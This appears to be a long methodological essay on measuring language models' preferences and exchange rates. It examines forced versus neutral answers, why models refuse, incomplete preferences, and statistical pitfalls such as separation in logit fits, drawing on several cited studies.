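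But "no preference" doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers have good reason to train models not to rank people by nationality, and a model can be trained to answer that nationality makes no difference without its other choices changing to match. A hiring manager can sincerely say that nationality makes no difference and still favour applicants from some countries. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may answer that it has no such preferences when asked directly, so the neutral answers fit their account about as well as the rival one.

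Davidson's model of ties shows why the neutral answers aren't enough to decide between the two. If the tie parameter ν is 1,000, an AI would say "no preference" 99.8% of the time when A and B have equal utilities and 99.7% of the time when the utilities differ by 2. An experiment with 330 answers could not detect that difference. Yet in a forced choice, the AI would pick the better option 88% of the time when the utilities differ by 2.

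Changing the number of lives would be more informative. Suppose a model's forced answers imply that 10 people from country X are worth one person from country Y. The table shows the answers we would expect from the model under three explanations when a neutral answer is available.

| People from X, against one from Y | The 10-to-1 rate is real, and neutral answers mark close calls | All lives count equally | The model won't rank nationalities at all |
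|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the person from Y | No preference | No preference |
| 3 | Save the person from Y | Save the three from X | No preference |
| 10 | No preference | Save the ten from X | No preference |
| 100 | Save the hundred from X | Save the hundred from X | No preference |

Khan and colleagues tested only the first row. GPT-4o's answers there contradict the first explanation, but they don't show whether the model values the options equally or follows a trained norm, because both would produce the same reply.

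Another experiment in the same paper gives some indirect evidence of a norm. Five models rated job applicants' cover letters on four-, five- and six-point scales, and only the five-point scale had a neutral middle. On a range from 0 to 1, the average ratings had a standard deviation between scales of just 0.03 to 0.09. Averages can hide shifts that cancel out, but these results show nothing like GPT-4o's complete collapse on countries. A neutral option may matter most on subjects where training discourages any preference.

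### What happens when neutral answers drop out

Mahajan and colleagues tested the two formats on 24 models. They ranked 16 values by each model's "stated" preferences, which are its answers to abstract comparisons. About half or more of these answers were neutral when the prompt allowed it. The researchers also ranked the values by each model's "revealed" preferences, which are the actions it chose in 3,000 dilemmas. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

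| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 suggests that forced answers about values contain a real ranking mixed with many arbitrary picks. Across 16 models, more capable models also tended to show higher correlations in the second format (rank correlation 0.58). Capability had no clear link with the correlations in the other two formats.

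Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. Each value is compared with 15 others. Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above three of them, firmly ranks creativity below three, and has no preference in either value's other 12 comparisons. If it must choose and picks at random in those 12, truthfulness will usually win between 6 and 12 of its comparisons and creativity between 3 and 9. The ranges overlap, so the forced ranking can put the two in the wrong order. If the model can give neutral answers and these are left out, truthfulness wins all its remaining comparisons and creativity wins none.

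Dropping the coin flips is an improvement if the aim is to find a model's firm priorities. It also makes a high correlation easier to get, because only the comparisons on which the model is most decided remain. For every model in the study, the higher correlation therefore leaves out about half of the comparisons or more.

The same scoring rule helps explain the collapse in the third format. If a model gives neutral answers to 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values, and the ranking will be mostly noise. Two random rankings of 16 items have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases, so correlations near zero, including mildly negative ones, are to be expected with so little data. The remaining dilemmas are also unusual, since something about them led the model to pick a side. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that gave neutral answers to more than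 99% of dilemmas, but a model just under that limit would still have only about 30 usable dilemmas.

Sparse data should matter less for the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models, which mostly kept choosing a side, than for versions of Mistral's 8B model, which gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. A cleaner test would compare the free and forced answers for each pair of values. For example, if a model picks truthfulness over privacy when it could have said "equal", the test would check whether it makes the same pick when it has to choose. Agreement on those pairs would show that forcing a choice doesn't change firm preferences, regardless of how it affects the correlation with the dilemmas.

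Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. If the ranking summed up what the model was trying to do, this should have brought its choices closer to the ranking. It did for a few small models, but it made the match worse for many others, including every Claude model. This is only modest evidence that the stated values play no part in the dilemmas, because a list of 16 priorities may be hard to apply.

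### The same question in other words

Exchange rates can also shift when answers are still forced and only the wording of the prompt changes. A critic reran the published code of Mazeika and colleagues on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after noticing that the prompt might not make clear that choosing one option ruled out the other. In the original prompt, one option might be that 600 Christians "are saved from terminal illness" and the other that 500 Muslims are. A model could read these as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, without inferring that the other group dies.

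The critic therefore spelled out both halves of each option. Option A became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and option B became 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dead. Both models then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, and the exchange rates moved towards 1 without reaching it. The added words should have changed nothing if the models had already understood the original prompt as a trade.

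The effect on money was even larger. In one test of the original wording, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of taking $30 over saving one Muslim from a terminal illness when the money was the second option, and almost no chance when it was the first. When the prompt spelled out the consequences, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either order. However, the 68% figure is unreliable. Mazeika tried the same prompt and found that the model nearly always saved the person, and when the critic repeated it, the probability changed from one session to the next.

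Mazeika replied that the team had meant the options as news about the world, compared with a normal baseline, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other. If so, the reworded prompt describes different states of the world, and it is unsurprising that the utilities differ. This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it narrows what they mean. Readers who hear that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for one Japanese life will think of a decision about who lives, and the exchange rates shrank under that reading.

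Mazeika also argued, with a good deal of evidence, that the utilities are stable under rewording. The team compared GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, different option labels, and prompts with typos. They also asked the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

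An exchange rate can change a lot even when the old and new utilities are strongly correlated. If two countries' utility curves have a slope of 0.5 and their unit utilities are 1.15 apart, the rate is 10 to 1. A new wording that halves the gap and keeps the slope the same lowers the rate to about 3 to 1. The preferred country is still the same, and if the test uses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives from each country, the old and new utilities have a correlation of 0.99, because most of the variation comes from the number of lives. Both the team's checks and the critic's result could therefore be correct, because the order of the outcomes would be fairly robust even though the size of the rates would depend on the prompt.

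Perhaps most importantly, Mazeika wrote in the reply that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. Mazeika compared the results without and with reasoning to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast and deliberate thinking. In this view, a model still has utilities, but they depend on how much it can think before it judges an outcome. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that, with the cover letters, asking for reasons significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

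This makes the original rates a poor guide to an AI that reasons before it acts, as most current agents do, but it doesn't show whether answers are more sincere with or without reasoning. Reasoning could help a model notice that it has no grounds for preferring one nationality, or it could give the model time to recall that it shouldn't express such a preference. Someone predicting the model's decisions needs to know which explanation is right only if the model will sometimes have to answer without reasoning.

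### Do preferred outcomes motivate models?

Forced answers predict other forced answers well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fit, which came from the same kind of forced question. Defenders of forced choice can argue that answers this orderly aren't artefacts, but a consistent habit of answering would produce the same accuracy as a deeply held value. The researchers also counted any reply they couldn't read as a choice as half a vote for each option, so a refusal would have looked like indifference.

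The same study also tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said the text would enter a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a certain number of people from one country. The researchers drew the outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of texts without being shown the outcomes.

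| Comparison | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The margin of error on the 51.2% includes 50%, and the result was no better when the two outcomes were further apart in utility. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Turning on reasoning for the essays made no difference.

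The other comparisons rule out some simple explanations. The models could write better, since they did when the prompt told them to try harder, and the judges noticed the improvement. The models also took the sponsor into account, since they wrote worse texts when the outcome was harmful. But that effect could be a partial refusal to help a harmful cause, which need not involve the kind of preference that the forced choices measure.

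The result is strong evidence that forced-choice utilities don't motivate models to do good work, at least in the models and tasks tested, but much weaker evidence about whether a free choice would produce a different ranking. A person can prefer saving an elephant to saving a cockroach and still write an equally good essay for either cause. The study cites research by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are closer to choices than essay quality is, so they are a fairer test of whether forced answers carry over to free choices.

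### People with and without an opt-out

Experiments on people support parts of both predictions. Dhar (1997) found that shoppers put off a choice more often when the options are about equally attractive, which is what we would expect if allowing people not to choose mainly removed close calls. Dhar also argued that people often have no settled ranking and work out their preferences because they have to choose. If so, a forced answer can sincerely express a preference that didn't exist before the question was asked.

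In 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson tested which options people choose less often when they may also choose nothing. People who have to choose and feel unsure often settle for a middle option because it is easy to justify. Letting them choose nothing made the middle option less popular, but made an option that clearly beat a similar one relatively more popular. An opt-out can thus change how options rank when people choose some of them mainly to get out of a difficult decision.

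In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) measured how an opt-out affects an exchange rate. They asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between two lifestyle programmes that differed in cost, expected weight loss, exercise schedule and other features. Each patient answered nine questions with an opt-out and the same nine without one, and about half of the questionnaires put the opt-out questions first.

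When patients could decline, 54% chose a programme on average, and 21.6% declined every time. In 13 of the 18 different questions, one programme lost a noticeably larger share of its support to the opt-out than the other did, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The features still had the same order of importance whether or not patients could decline.

The patients also rarely switched programmes. Veldwijk and colleagues report that 93% of answers were consistent between the formats, but they counted every opt-out as consistent. If the 7% of inconsistent answers all came from the 54% who chose a programme, about 13% of those choices changed to a different programme when patients could not opt out. Some of these switches would probably have happened even if patients had answered the same question twice.

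Willingness to pay was less stable than the ranking:

| Improvement in the programme | Forced choice | With an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| A general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one | €44 a year | €19 a year |
| Individual consultations instead of groups of 10 | €114 a year | €134 a year |
| 10 kg more weight loss | €77 a year | €98 a year |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. The figures are ratios of fitted coefficients. In the forced format, the two exercise schedules differed by 0.43 units of utility and paying €100 lowered utility by 0.97 units, which gives €44. With an opt-out, the difference between the schedules shrank to 0.15, while the utility lost by paying €100 fell only to 0.78. Comparing only the order of the features would not have revealed this change.

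Close calls and poor value don't explain all the opt-outs. Patients declined more often when the opt-out came in the first half of the questionnaire, and those with less education declined more often than those with more. Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that some people declined because the questions were difficult, and became more willing to choose with practice. They found that leaving out everyone who always declined made no notable difference to the results.

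### A split-sample test

Because each patient answered in both formats, the first set of answers could influence the second. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this by starting a new session for every run and assigning the format at random. One group of runs would offer only A and B, a second would add "no preference", and a third would add "neither". The groups would otherwise use the same set of prompts, with several wordings and both orders of the options. Three comparisons would then show how far the forced answers can be trusted for that model.

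1. The researcher compares the share of neutral answers for each pair with the forced split. If neutral answers mark close calls, they should be common for pairs that split 11 to 9 and rare for pairs that split 20 to 0. A high share across all pairs points to a norm or a habit.
2. The researcher checks whether the runs that still choose favour the same option. Suppose a model picks A in 150 of 200 forced runs, and in another 200 runs it gives 80 neutral answers. The remaining 120 should split about 90 to 30, or somewhat more strongly towards A if the neutral answers came mostly from runs that would have picked B. An even split of 60 to 60 would be far outside the range of chance.
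3. The researcher fits an exchange rate to each group, with a margin of error, and compares the rates as well as the rankings. The patients' answers about exercise schedules show why the rankings alone are not enough.

For the country questions, the second comparison would fail if a model gave nothing but neutral answers, as GPT-4o did with one life on each side. The researcher would then need to vary the numbers until the model picked a side. Suppose it saves one person from Y when the alternative is fewer than two people from X, gives neutral answers from two to 50, and saves the people from X when there are more than 50. If its reluctance to choose is equally strong in both directions and utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, the exchange rate lies at the geometric middle of the neutral range:

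√(2 × 50) = 10

A model that valued both nationalities equally would have a neutral range centred on 1, for example from one-fifth to five. The free answers would then yield an exchange rate to compare with the forced one, even though most were neutral. If the model still answered "no preference" with 100,000 people on one side and one person on the other, its free answers would yield no exchange rate, and the researcher could report the forced rate only as a description of how the model answers when it has to choose.

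## Does a refusal depend on the options or on the question?

If a model refuses because of what the options are worth to it, each refusal is evidence about its utilities, and it is right to fit refusals alongside choices, as View two does. But if it refuses because of the topic, the wording or a persona in the prompt, the refusal shows how the model handles that question and almost nothing about which option it prefers. A researcher who fitted utilities to such refusals would wrongly infer that the model dislikes the options.

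### How refusals change with the donation

Suppose Model T can refuse to answer the lie question, and a researcher records how often it refuses at each donation. The table shows the expected refusal rates under three explanations.

| Donation | The choice is difficult | Refusing is an opt-out | A trained policy covers the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4% | 50% | 30% |
| $100 | 21% | 47% | 30% |
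| $1,000 | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 21% | 11% | 30% |
| $100,000 | 4% | 2% | 30% |

The figures for a difficult choice come from a formula that *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) proposed for people who put off hard decisions. The formula raises each option's ordinary logit probability to a power greater than 1 and gives the remaining probability to not choosing. With a power of 2, Model T behaves as if it made the choice twice and answered only when the results agreed. Its refusal rate then peaks at 50% when the two options are equally good.

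The opt-out figures use View two's formula and assign a value of zero to both "no" and refusing. In these figures, refusals are common when the donation is small because accepting is then a poor alternative. If refusals instead come from a trained policy, the size of the donation doesn't affect the refusal rate, but rewording the question could move the rate to 5% or 80% at every amount.

View two's formula fits the policy column only if the utility of refusing rises from −0.8 at $10 to 3.2 at $100,000, although a refusal brings no donation at either amount. If the utility of refusing changes with the offer, the formula probably doesn't apply.

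The effect of dropping refusals also depends on their cause. If they come from difficulty, as in Gerasimou's formula, dropping them doubles the fitted slope from 2 to 4. Every utility gap then looks twice as large as it is, but the exchange rate is still $1,000. Under the other two explanations, dropping refusals changes neither the slope nor the exchange rate if the refusals replace "yes" and "no" answers in proportion. If a policy mostly replaces one of the two answers, dropping the refusals shifts the exchange rate, as described under View three.

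People put off choices when the options are close, when both are poor, and when the decision is important. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, review experiments showing the first two effects, which can work against each other. Dhar found that replacing a good option with a bad one can make people more willing to choose, because the decision becomes easier. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money. This held whatever the options were, unless one was clearly better. Refusals that depend on the question are therefore not unique to trained models.

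### Five models of indecision

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, compared several explanations by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney and letting them flip a coin instead. Their formulas give each of the three responses a score, and the multinomial logit converts the scores into probabilities. In the table, u is the utility of giving the kidney to a patient and λ is a threshold.

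| Model | Score for choosing patient i over j | Score for flipping a coin | People flip when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | u(i) − u(j) | λ | the patients are close in value |
| Max-δ | u(i) − u(j) | 2·abs(u(i) − u(j)) − λ | the patients are far apart in value |
| Min-U | u(i) | λ | both options are poor |
| Max-U | u(i) | 2·min(u(i), u(j)) − λ | both options are good |
| Dom | i's smallest advantage over j on any attribute | λ | neither patient is better on every attribute |

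Min-δ is equivalent to Davidson's model of ties, and Min-U is View two's opt-out.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted the models separately to 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once, using 20 decisions from each. Min-δ fitted best for 29 people, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11, Min-U for eight and Dom for none. Simple baselines fitted best for six people and a neural network for the other 30, but the network had mostly memorised the answers and typically did worse than guessing on new ones. The researchers conclude that people have different reasons for indecision. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the five models predicted new decisions about equally well. They typically gave the actual answer a probability of 39% to 44%, compared with 33% for guessing.

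A smaller experiment tested whether people flip a coin only when the patients are about equal. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and another 62 could flip a coin instead. McElfresh and colleagues compared how often each group chose the less popular patient, first dropping the coin flips and then counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the result from the group that had to choose, so they rejected the idea. But Rao and Kupper's threshold model, in which people flip when the difference is too small to notice, predicts much the same pattern with a utility gap of 1.6 and a threshold of 1.05.

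| Share of votes for the less popular patient | People | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 17% | 17% |
| Coin flips dropped | 11% | 9% |
| Coin flips counted as half votes | 23% | 22% |

The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust both ways of counting, but it doesn't rule out that people mostly flip a coin when the choice is close. One of the study's examples fits that explanation well. When two patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Forced choices therefore need careful interpretation, because a lopsided split can come from a difference that people consider too small to matter.

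*Who Gets the Kidney?* offered AI models answers based on some of these indecision models. Dickerson and colleagues replaced "Flip a coin" with "Both patients deserve the kidney" (Max-U), "Neither patient deserves the kidney" (Min-U), or "Both patients are too similar" (Min-δ). They also tried "I need more information". The AI models rarely chose any of these answers, but the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

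The published rates combine all 14 scenarios, so they show that wording affects these two models' answers but not whether the options do too. A breakdown by scenario would help show this. If a model's answers accurately describe its preferences, it should select "too similar" most often for pairs that it splits evenly in a forced choice, and "neither" most often for pairs in which both patients rank low. If it selects each answer at the same rate in every scenario, its answers probably depend mostly on the wording.

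### A regression on gap, level and wording

A researcher can test the three explanations together by fitting a logit model to whether each run ended in a refusal:

ln[P(refuse)/P(answer)] = c₀ + c₁·G + c₂·L + c₃·W

G is the size of the gap between V(A) and V(B). L is ln[exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))], which measures how good the pair is overall. It gives most weight to the better option, since one acceptable option is enough to make answering worthwhile. W is 1 if the prompt has a certain feature, such as a persona or the word "lie", and 0 otherwise.

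If models refuse because the choice is difficult, c₁ should be negative. If refusing is an opt-out, View two's formula implies that c₂ is −1 and c₁ is zero. If a policy triggers the refusals, c₃ should be large, and c₁ and c₂ should be close to zero.

Harmful tasks tend to have low utilities and also involve subjects that models learn to refuse, so Anthropic's finding that Claude rated most harmful tasks below "Do nothing" could have either cause. To separate the two, a researcher could add pairs that are unpleasant but harmless, such as two long and pointless typing jobs, and pairs that are good but touch on a sensitive subject, such as two donations to clinics for torture victims. A model that refuses because both options are worse than doing nothing should refuse to choose between the typing jobs, while one that refuses because of the subject should refuse to choose between the donations.

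The utilities should come from other questions, such as comparisons of each option with a third, or from ratings, because selective refusals can distort the gap measured by comparing A and B directly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models rate each course of action in a dilemma separately, which measures the gap without a forced choice. Huang also treated the dilemma, not the reply, as the unit of evidence. More than 1.35 million replies gave precise rates for each dilemma, but the main comparisons rested on at most 18 dilemmas. A regression on refusals needs the same caution, because a thousand runs of one prompt are evidence about only one pair of options.

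Identifying refusals can also introduce errors. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform significantly worse than proprietary ones. The paper defines refusals as replies that decline a request to maintain safety and ethical standards. That definition suits a study of content moderation, but here it would assume the cause of a refusal, which is what we are trying to determine.

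Even if c₃ is large, a model's values could still influence whether it refuses. It could prefer not to be the one who decides who lives, much as people in moral dilemmas often say they don't want to play God. View two could represent this by letting the utility of refusing vary with the question. But we still couldn't infer from the refusals which of the two people the model would rather save.

### Incomplete preferences

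A model might also refuse because it has a preferential gap, so that it neither prefers one option nor considers the two equal. Standard utility theory rules this out by assuming completeness, meaning that a chooser either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of the theory without that assumption.

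The small-improvement test for such gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces back to the 1950s, has three steps when a model can decline the lie question:

1. The model declines to choose between telling the truth and lying for a $1,000 donation.
2. It still declines when the donation is $1,100.
3. It prefers a $1,100 donation to a $1,000 donation when everything else is the same.

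Together, these answers rule out indifference at $1,000, since the extra $100 would have tipped the balance.

Noise makes a single small step less conclusive. For Model T, which is exactly indifferent at $1,000, the extra $100 raises the chance of acceptance in a forced choice only from 50% to 52%. A researcher would learn more by increasing the donation in larger steps and recording whether the model declines at each one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a suitable design, which compares every step of 100 "ladders" of graded outcomes with 30 fixed outcomes. Adding an option to decline would show how many steps of improvement it takes before the model chooses.

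A standing refusal policy would also produce the answers that the test treats as proof of an incomplete preference. Suppose a developer trained a model to decline every question that offers money for a lie. The model would decline at $1,000 and at $1,100, but would pick the larger of two donations when no lie was involved. It might still have a firm preference for honesty that the policy hides.

A choice with an obvious answer can show whether a model refuses because of the options or because of the question. For example, the researcher could ask it to choose between telling a lie with no donation and telling the truth with a $1,000 donation. The second option is better for both honesty and charity, so a model that only has trouble weighing one against the other has no reason to refuse. If it refuses anyway, it is probably reacting to the subject of the question.

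Philosophers also dispute what the test proves. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options where "better than" is too vague to settle the comparison. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* notes that the test assumes preferences are transitive, so they never go round in circles. Someone who assumes completeness instead could use the same answers to show that transitivity fails. This objection is fairly serious for language models, since they don't always choose consistently.

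Models may also fail to notice when options are incomparable. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received descriptions of incomplete preferences and had to work out which bundle of goods the preferences favoured. When the description left this open, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. The preferences were supplied in the prompt rather than the models' own, so the result is only indirect evidence about why models refuse.

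### What triggers refusals in practice

The clearest evidence that refusals depend on the question comes from *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025). Kim, Kwon and colleagues gave three models 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars, with and without a persona instruction such as "You are a man". The table shows how often two of the models clearly chose whom to save.

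| Persona | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| High school education | 75.9% | 97.1% |
| Non-religious | 67.1% | 97.4% |
| Progressive | 36.2% | 92.5% |
| Woman | 17.1% | 94.6% |
| Man | 11.4% | 96.6% |
| Conservative | 7.2% | 97.4% |
| Very religious | 6.0% | 89.9% |

The missing answers include unclear replies as well as refusals. If most were refusals, the male persona multiplied Llama 2's odds of refusing by about 100, which corresponds to a c₃ of 4.7. If these refusals were an opt-out, telling the model it was a man would have to lower the utility of both options by 4.7 units across the dilemmas, and telling it that it was a woman would have to lower them by nearly as much. A trained reluctance to combine personal characteristics with life-and-death decisions is a much simpler explanation.

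The low answer rates also weaken any comparison of the personas' values. Llama 2's choices as a very religious person come from only 6% of its replies, and the choices missing from the other 94% might have been different. The format of the questions may matter as much as the persona, since Llama 2 models answered none of the Moral Machine dilemmas in the study by Vida and colleagues.

Models newer than Llama 2 can also refuse a whole subject. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models photographs of people and asked about their moral, ethical and political values. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the time, while the older Gemma 3 12B answered often enough to be included in the main analysis. The prompts didn't ask the models to choose between two outcomes, so the refusals can't be explained by options that were nearly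 equal or both bad.

Huang's experiment covered 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models in 23 configurations, and 4.3% of the replies counted as refusals. Most of the refusals concerned just two versions of a dilemma about a vet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused these even when the question was reversed to favour the other course of action.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the options in the vet dilemmas when its reasoning was off or set to low effort. When Huang gave it a fixed budget for reasoning, it refused none. More careful thought probably doesn't explain the change, because the model typically used only about seven tokens of that budget across the experiment. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. Huang attributes the refusals to the provider's content rules, so they may not reflect a choice by the model. Whatever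 the cause, the refusal rate went from almost 100% to zero while the options stayed the same, which is very hard to reconcile with a fixed utility for refusing.

In 118 of its 121 flagged replies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the dilemma but refused to put a moral question on a numerical scale. Of those 118 replies, 81 concerned assisted suicide. Huang classed them as failures to follow the format. That seems right for a study of choices, because a model that refuses to score assisted suicide from 0 to 10 can still say what it would do. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies across 21 configurations clearly committed to one course of action.

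## Can data tell a very high exchange rate from an infinite one?

Model N answered every question and turned down every donation. Under View four its price is above $100,000, while under View five no donation would be large enough to change its choice. Rejections alone cannot show that View five is right, because a model that would switch only at a thousand times the largest offer tested would reject the same offers. One genuine acceptance, however, would show that the rate is finite.

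### Why there is no best estimate

Suppose Model N's chance of accepting follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2, the same as Model T's, so only the exchange rate is unknown. The table shows, for each exchange rate, the probability that a model with that rate would reject all 100 offers.

| Exchange rate | Probability of 100 rejections |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| $1 million | 5% |
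| $10 million | 66% |
| $100 million | 94% |
| $1 billion | 99.2% |
| $10 billion | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 100% |

The likelihood rises with each row of the table, so no finite rate fits best. The replies are strong evidence against a rate of $1 million, but they are only 1.008 times as likely under an infinite rate as under a rate of $1 billion. Ten times as many rejections at the same amounts would raise that ratio only to 1.08.

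In 1984 Adelin Albert and John Anderson showed that a logit model has no finite best fit if some combination of the attributes separates the acceptances from the rejections, either perfectly or with ties only on the boundary. Model N has no acceptances, which is the most extreme form of separation. If the slope must also be estimated, the usual algorithm starts with a flat curve and lowers it until the improvement in fit is too small to matter. The slope b stays at zero apart from rounding error, so the formula 10^(−a/b) gives either an enormous sum or a tiny fraction of a cent, depending on the sign of the error.

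Lester Ford found the matching condition for paired comparisons in 1957. For every way of splitting the outcomes into two groups, at least one outcome in each group must have beaten an outcome in the other. The condition fails if every truthful outcome beats every outcome with a lie. The fit of the Bradley-Terry model then keeps improving as the gap between the two groups grows, so no finite estimate of the gap is best, but software usually returns a finite number anyway.

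### Extending a curve past the last offer

Pairwise fits can avoid separation if both goods are also compared with many other outcomes. Suppose such a fit gives honesty a utility of 1.5 and a donation of m dollars a utility of 0.2·ln m − 2. The utilities are equal when ln m is 17.5, so the exchange rate is about $40 million, although the researcher asked about no amount above $100,000. The fit is compatible with the rejections because honesty's utility is still 1.2 units higher at $100,000. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model would accept only about once in 700 runs.

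But another curve describes the same answers almost equally well:

U(m) = −0.62 + 2·tanh(0.105·[ln m − 6.91])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At each of the five tested donations, the tanh curve is within 0.03 units of the logarithmic one, which is far too close to distinguish with 20 runs per question. But the tanh curve never rises above 1.38, so no donation makes up for the lie. Whether the exchange rate comes out as $40 million or infinity therefore depends entirely on the shape of the curve the researcher assumed for money.

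Even with the logarithm, the exchange rate remains sensitive to the slope, as described under View one. Lowering the slope from 0.2 to 0.15, with the utility of $1,000 unchanged, raises the rate from $40 million to about $1.4 billion.

### Corrections that always return a number

When separation leaves a model without a best fit, statisticians often use David Firth's 1993 correction, which multiplies the likelihood by a penalty that pulls extreme coefficients towards zero. With one donation amount and a known slope, this is equivalent to adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to the data.

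For Model N's 20 rejections at $100,000, the corrected log-odds of accepting are ln(0.5/20.5), or −3.7. With a slope of 2, each tenfold increase in the donation adds 2 to the log-odds, so they reach zero after about 1.86 tenfold increases, at $7 million. The same calculation gives about $99 million for 200 rejections and $1.4 billion for 2,000. Additional rejections are evidence that Model N rarely accepts $100,000. But the estimate would keep growing even if the true exchange rate were infinite, so a reported value of "$7 million" mostly reflects the number of trials.

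A Bayesian prior can have a similar effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses a prior that rules out an infinite rate in advance. The fitted weight on money averaged 0.085 in games and 0.016 in one-off choices, even for personas whose instructions gave money no weight of its own. A finite estimate from such a fit is therefore weak evidence that a finite rate exists.

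Reporting the weights instead of the rate makes this easier to see. If the plausible range for the money weight runs from almost zero to 0.02, the rate is at least 49 and has no clear upper limit.

### One accidental "yes"

A single error can also make an infinite exchange rate look finite. Suppose Model N outputs "yes" in one of its 100 runs only because of chance in word sampling. The table shows the results of an ordinary logit fit that estimates both the slope and the exchange rate.

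| Donation at which the slip occurs | Fitted exchange rate |
|---|---|
| $10 | Approaches $10, with acceptance falling as the donation grows |
| $100 | Under a thousandth of a cent, with acceptance falling as the donation grows |
| $1,000 | None, because the curve is flat |
| $10,000 | About $360 billion |
| $100,000 | Approaches $100,000 |

If the researcher instead fixes the slope at 2, the estimate is about $3.6 million wherever the slip occurs. We can learn little about Model N from any of these figures, since 99 of its 100 replies were "no". The problem is probably common in large pairwise fits. With tens of thousands of replies, a few slips between two groups of outcomes are almost certain, and they are enough to satisfy Ford's condition and put a finite distance between the groups.

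A better way to handle slips is to add a lapse rate, which works like the coin flip described under View one. If the model picks at random on 2% of runs and never accepts on purpose, it will still say "yes" about once in 100 runs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences* also estimated a lapse rate, and ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times because repeating a question helps separate random choices from preferences.

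The lapse rate should come from questions with an obvious answer, because a flexible lapse term can also count real acceptances as lapses. Buchanan and Foster included such questions in their portfolio test, in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Open-weight models gave the better portfolio a higher score in all 1,260 comparisons, and its lead in log-odds averaged 6.1. At that lead and a temperature of 1, sampling would pick the worse portfolio about once in 450 runs. If Model N gave "yes" answers at a similar rate, equally spread over $10 and $100,000, a researcher would have no reason to infer a price.

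### The lower limit depends on the slope

A cautious researcher might report only a lower limit instead of an estimate, but a limit above $100,000 also requires an assumption. Twenty rejections at $100,000 are consistent with an acceptance rate of up to 13.9%, or −1.82 in log-odds. If the log-odds rise by b with each tenfold increase in the amount, they reach zero after 1.82/b such increases, so the limit depends on the value assumed for b.

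| Assumed slope b | 95% lower limit on the exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | $230,000 |
| 2 | $0.8 million |
| 1 | $6.6 million |
| 0.5 | $440 million |

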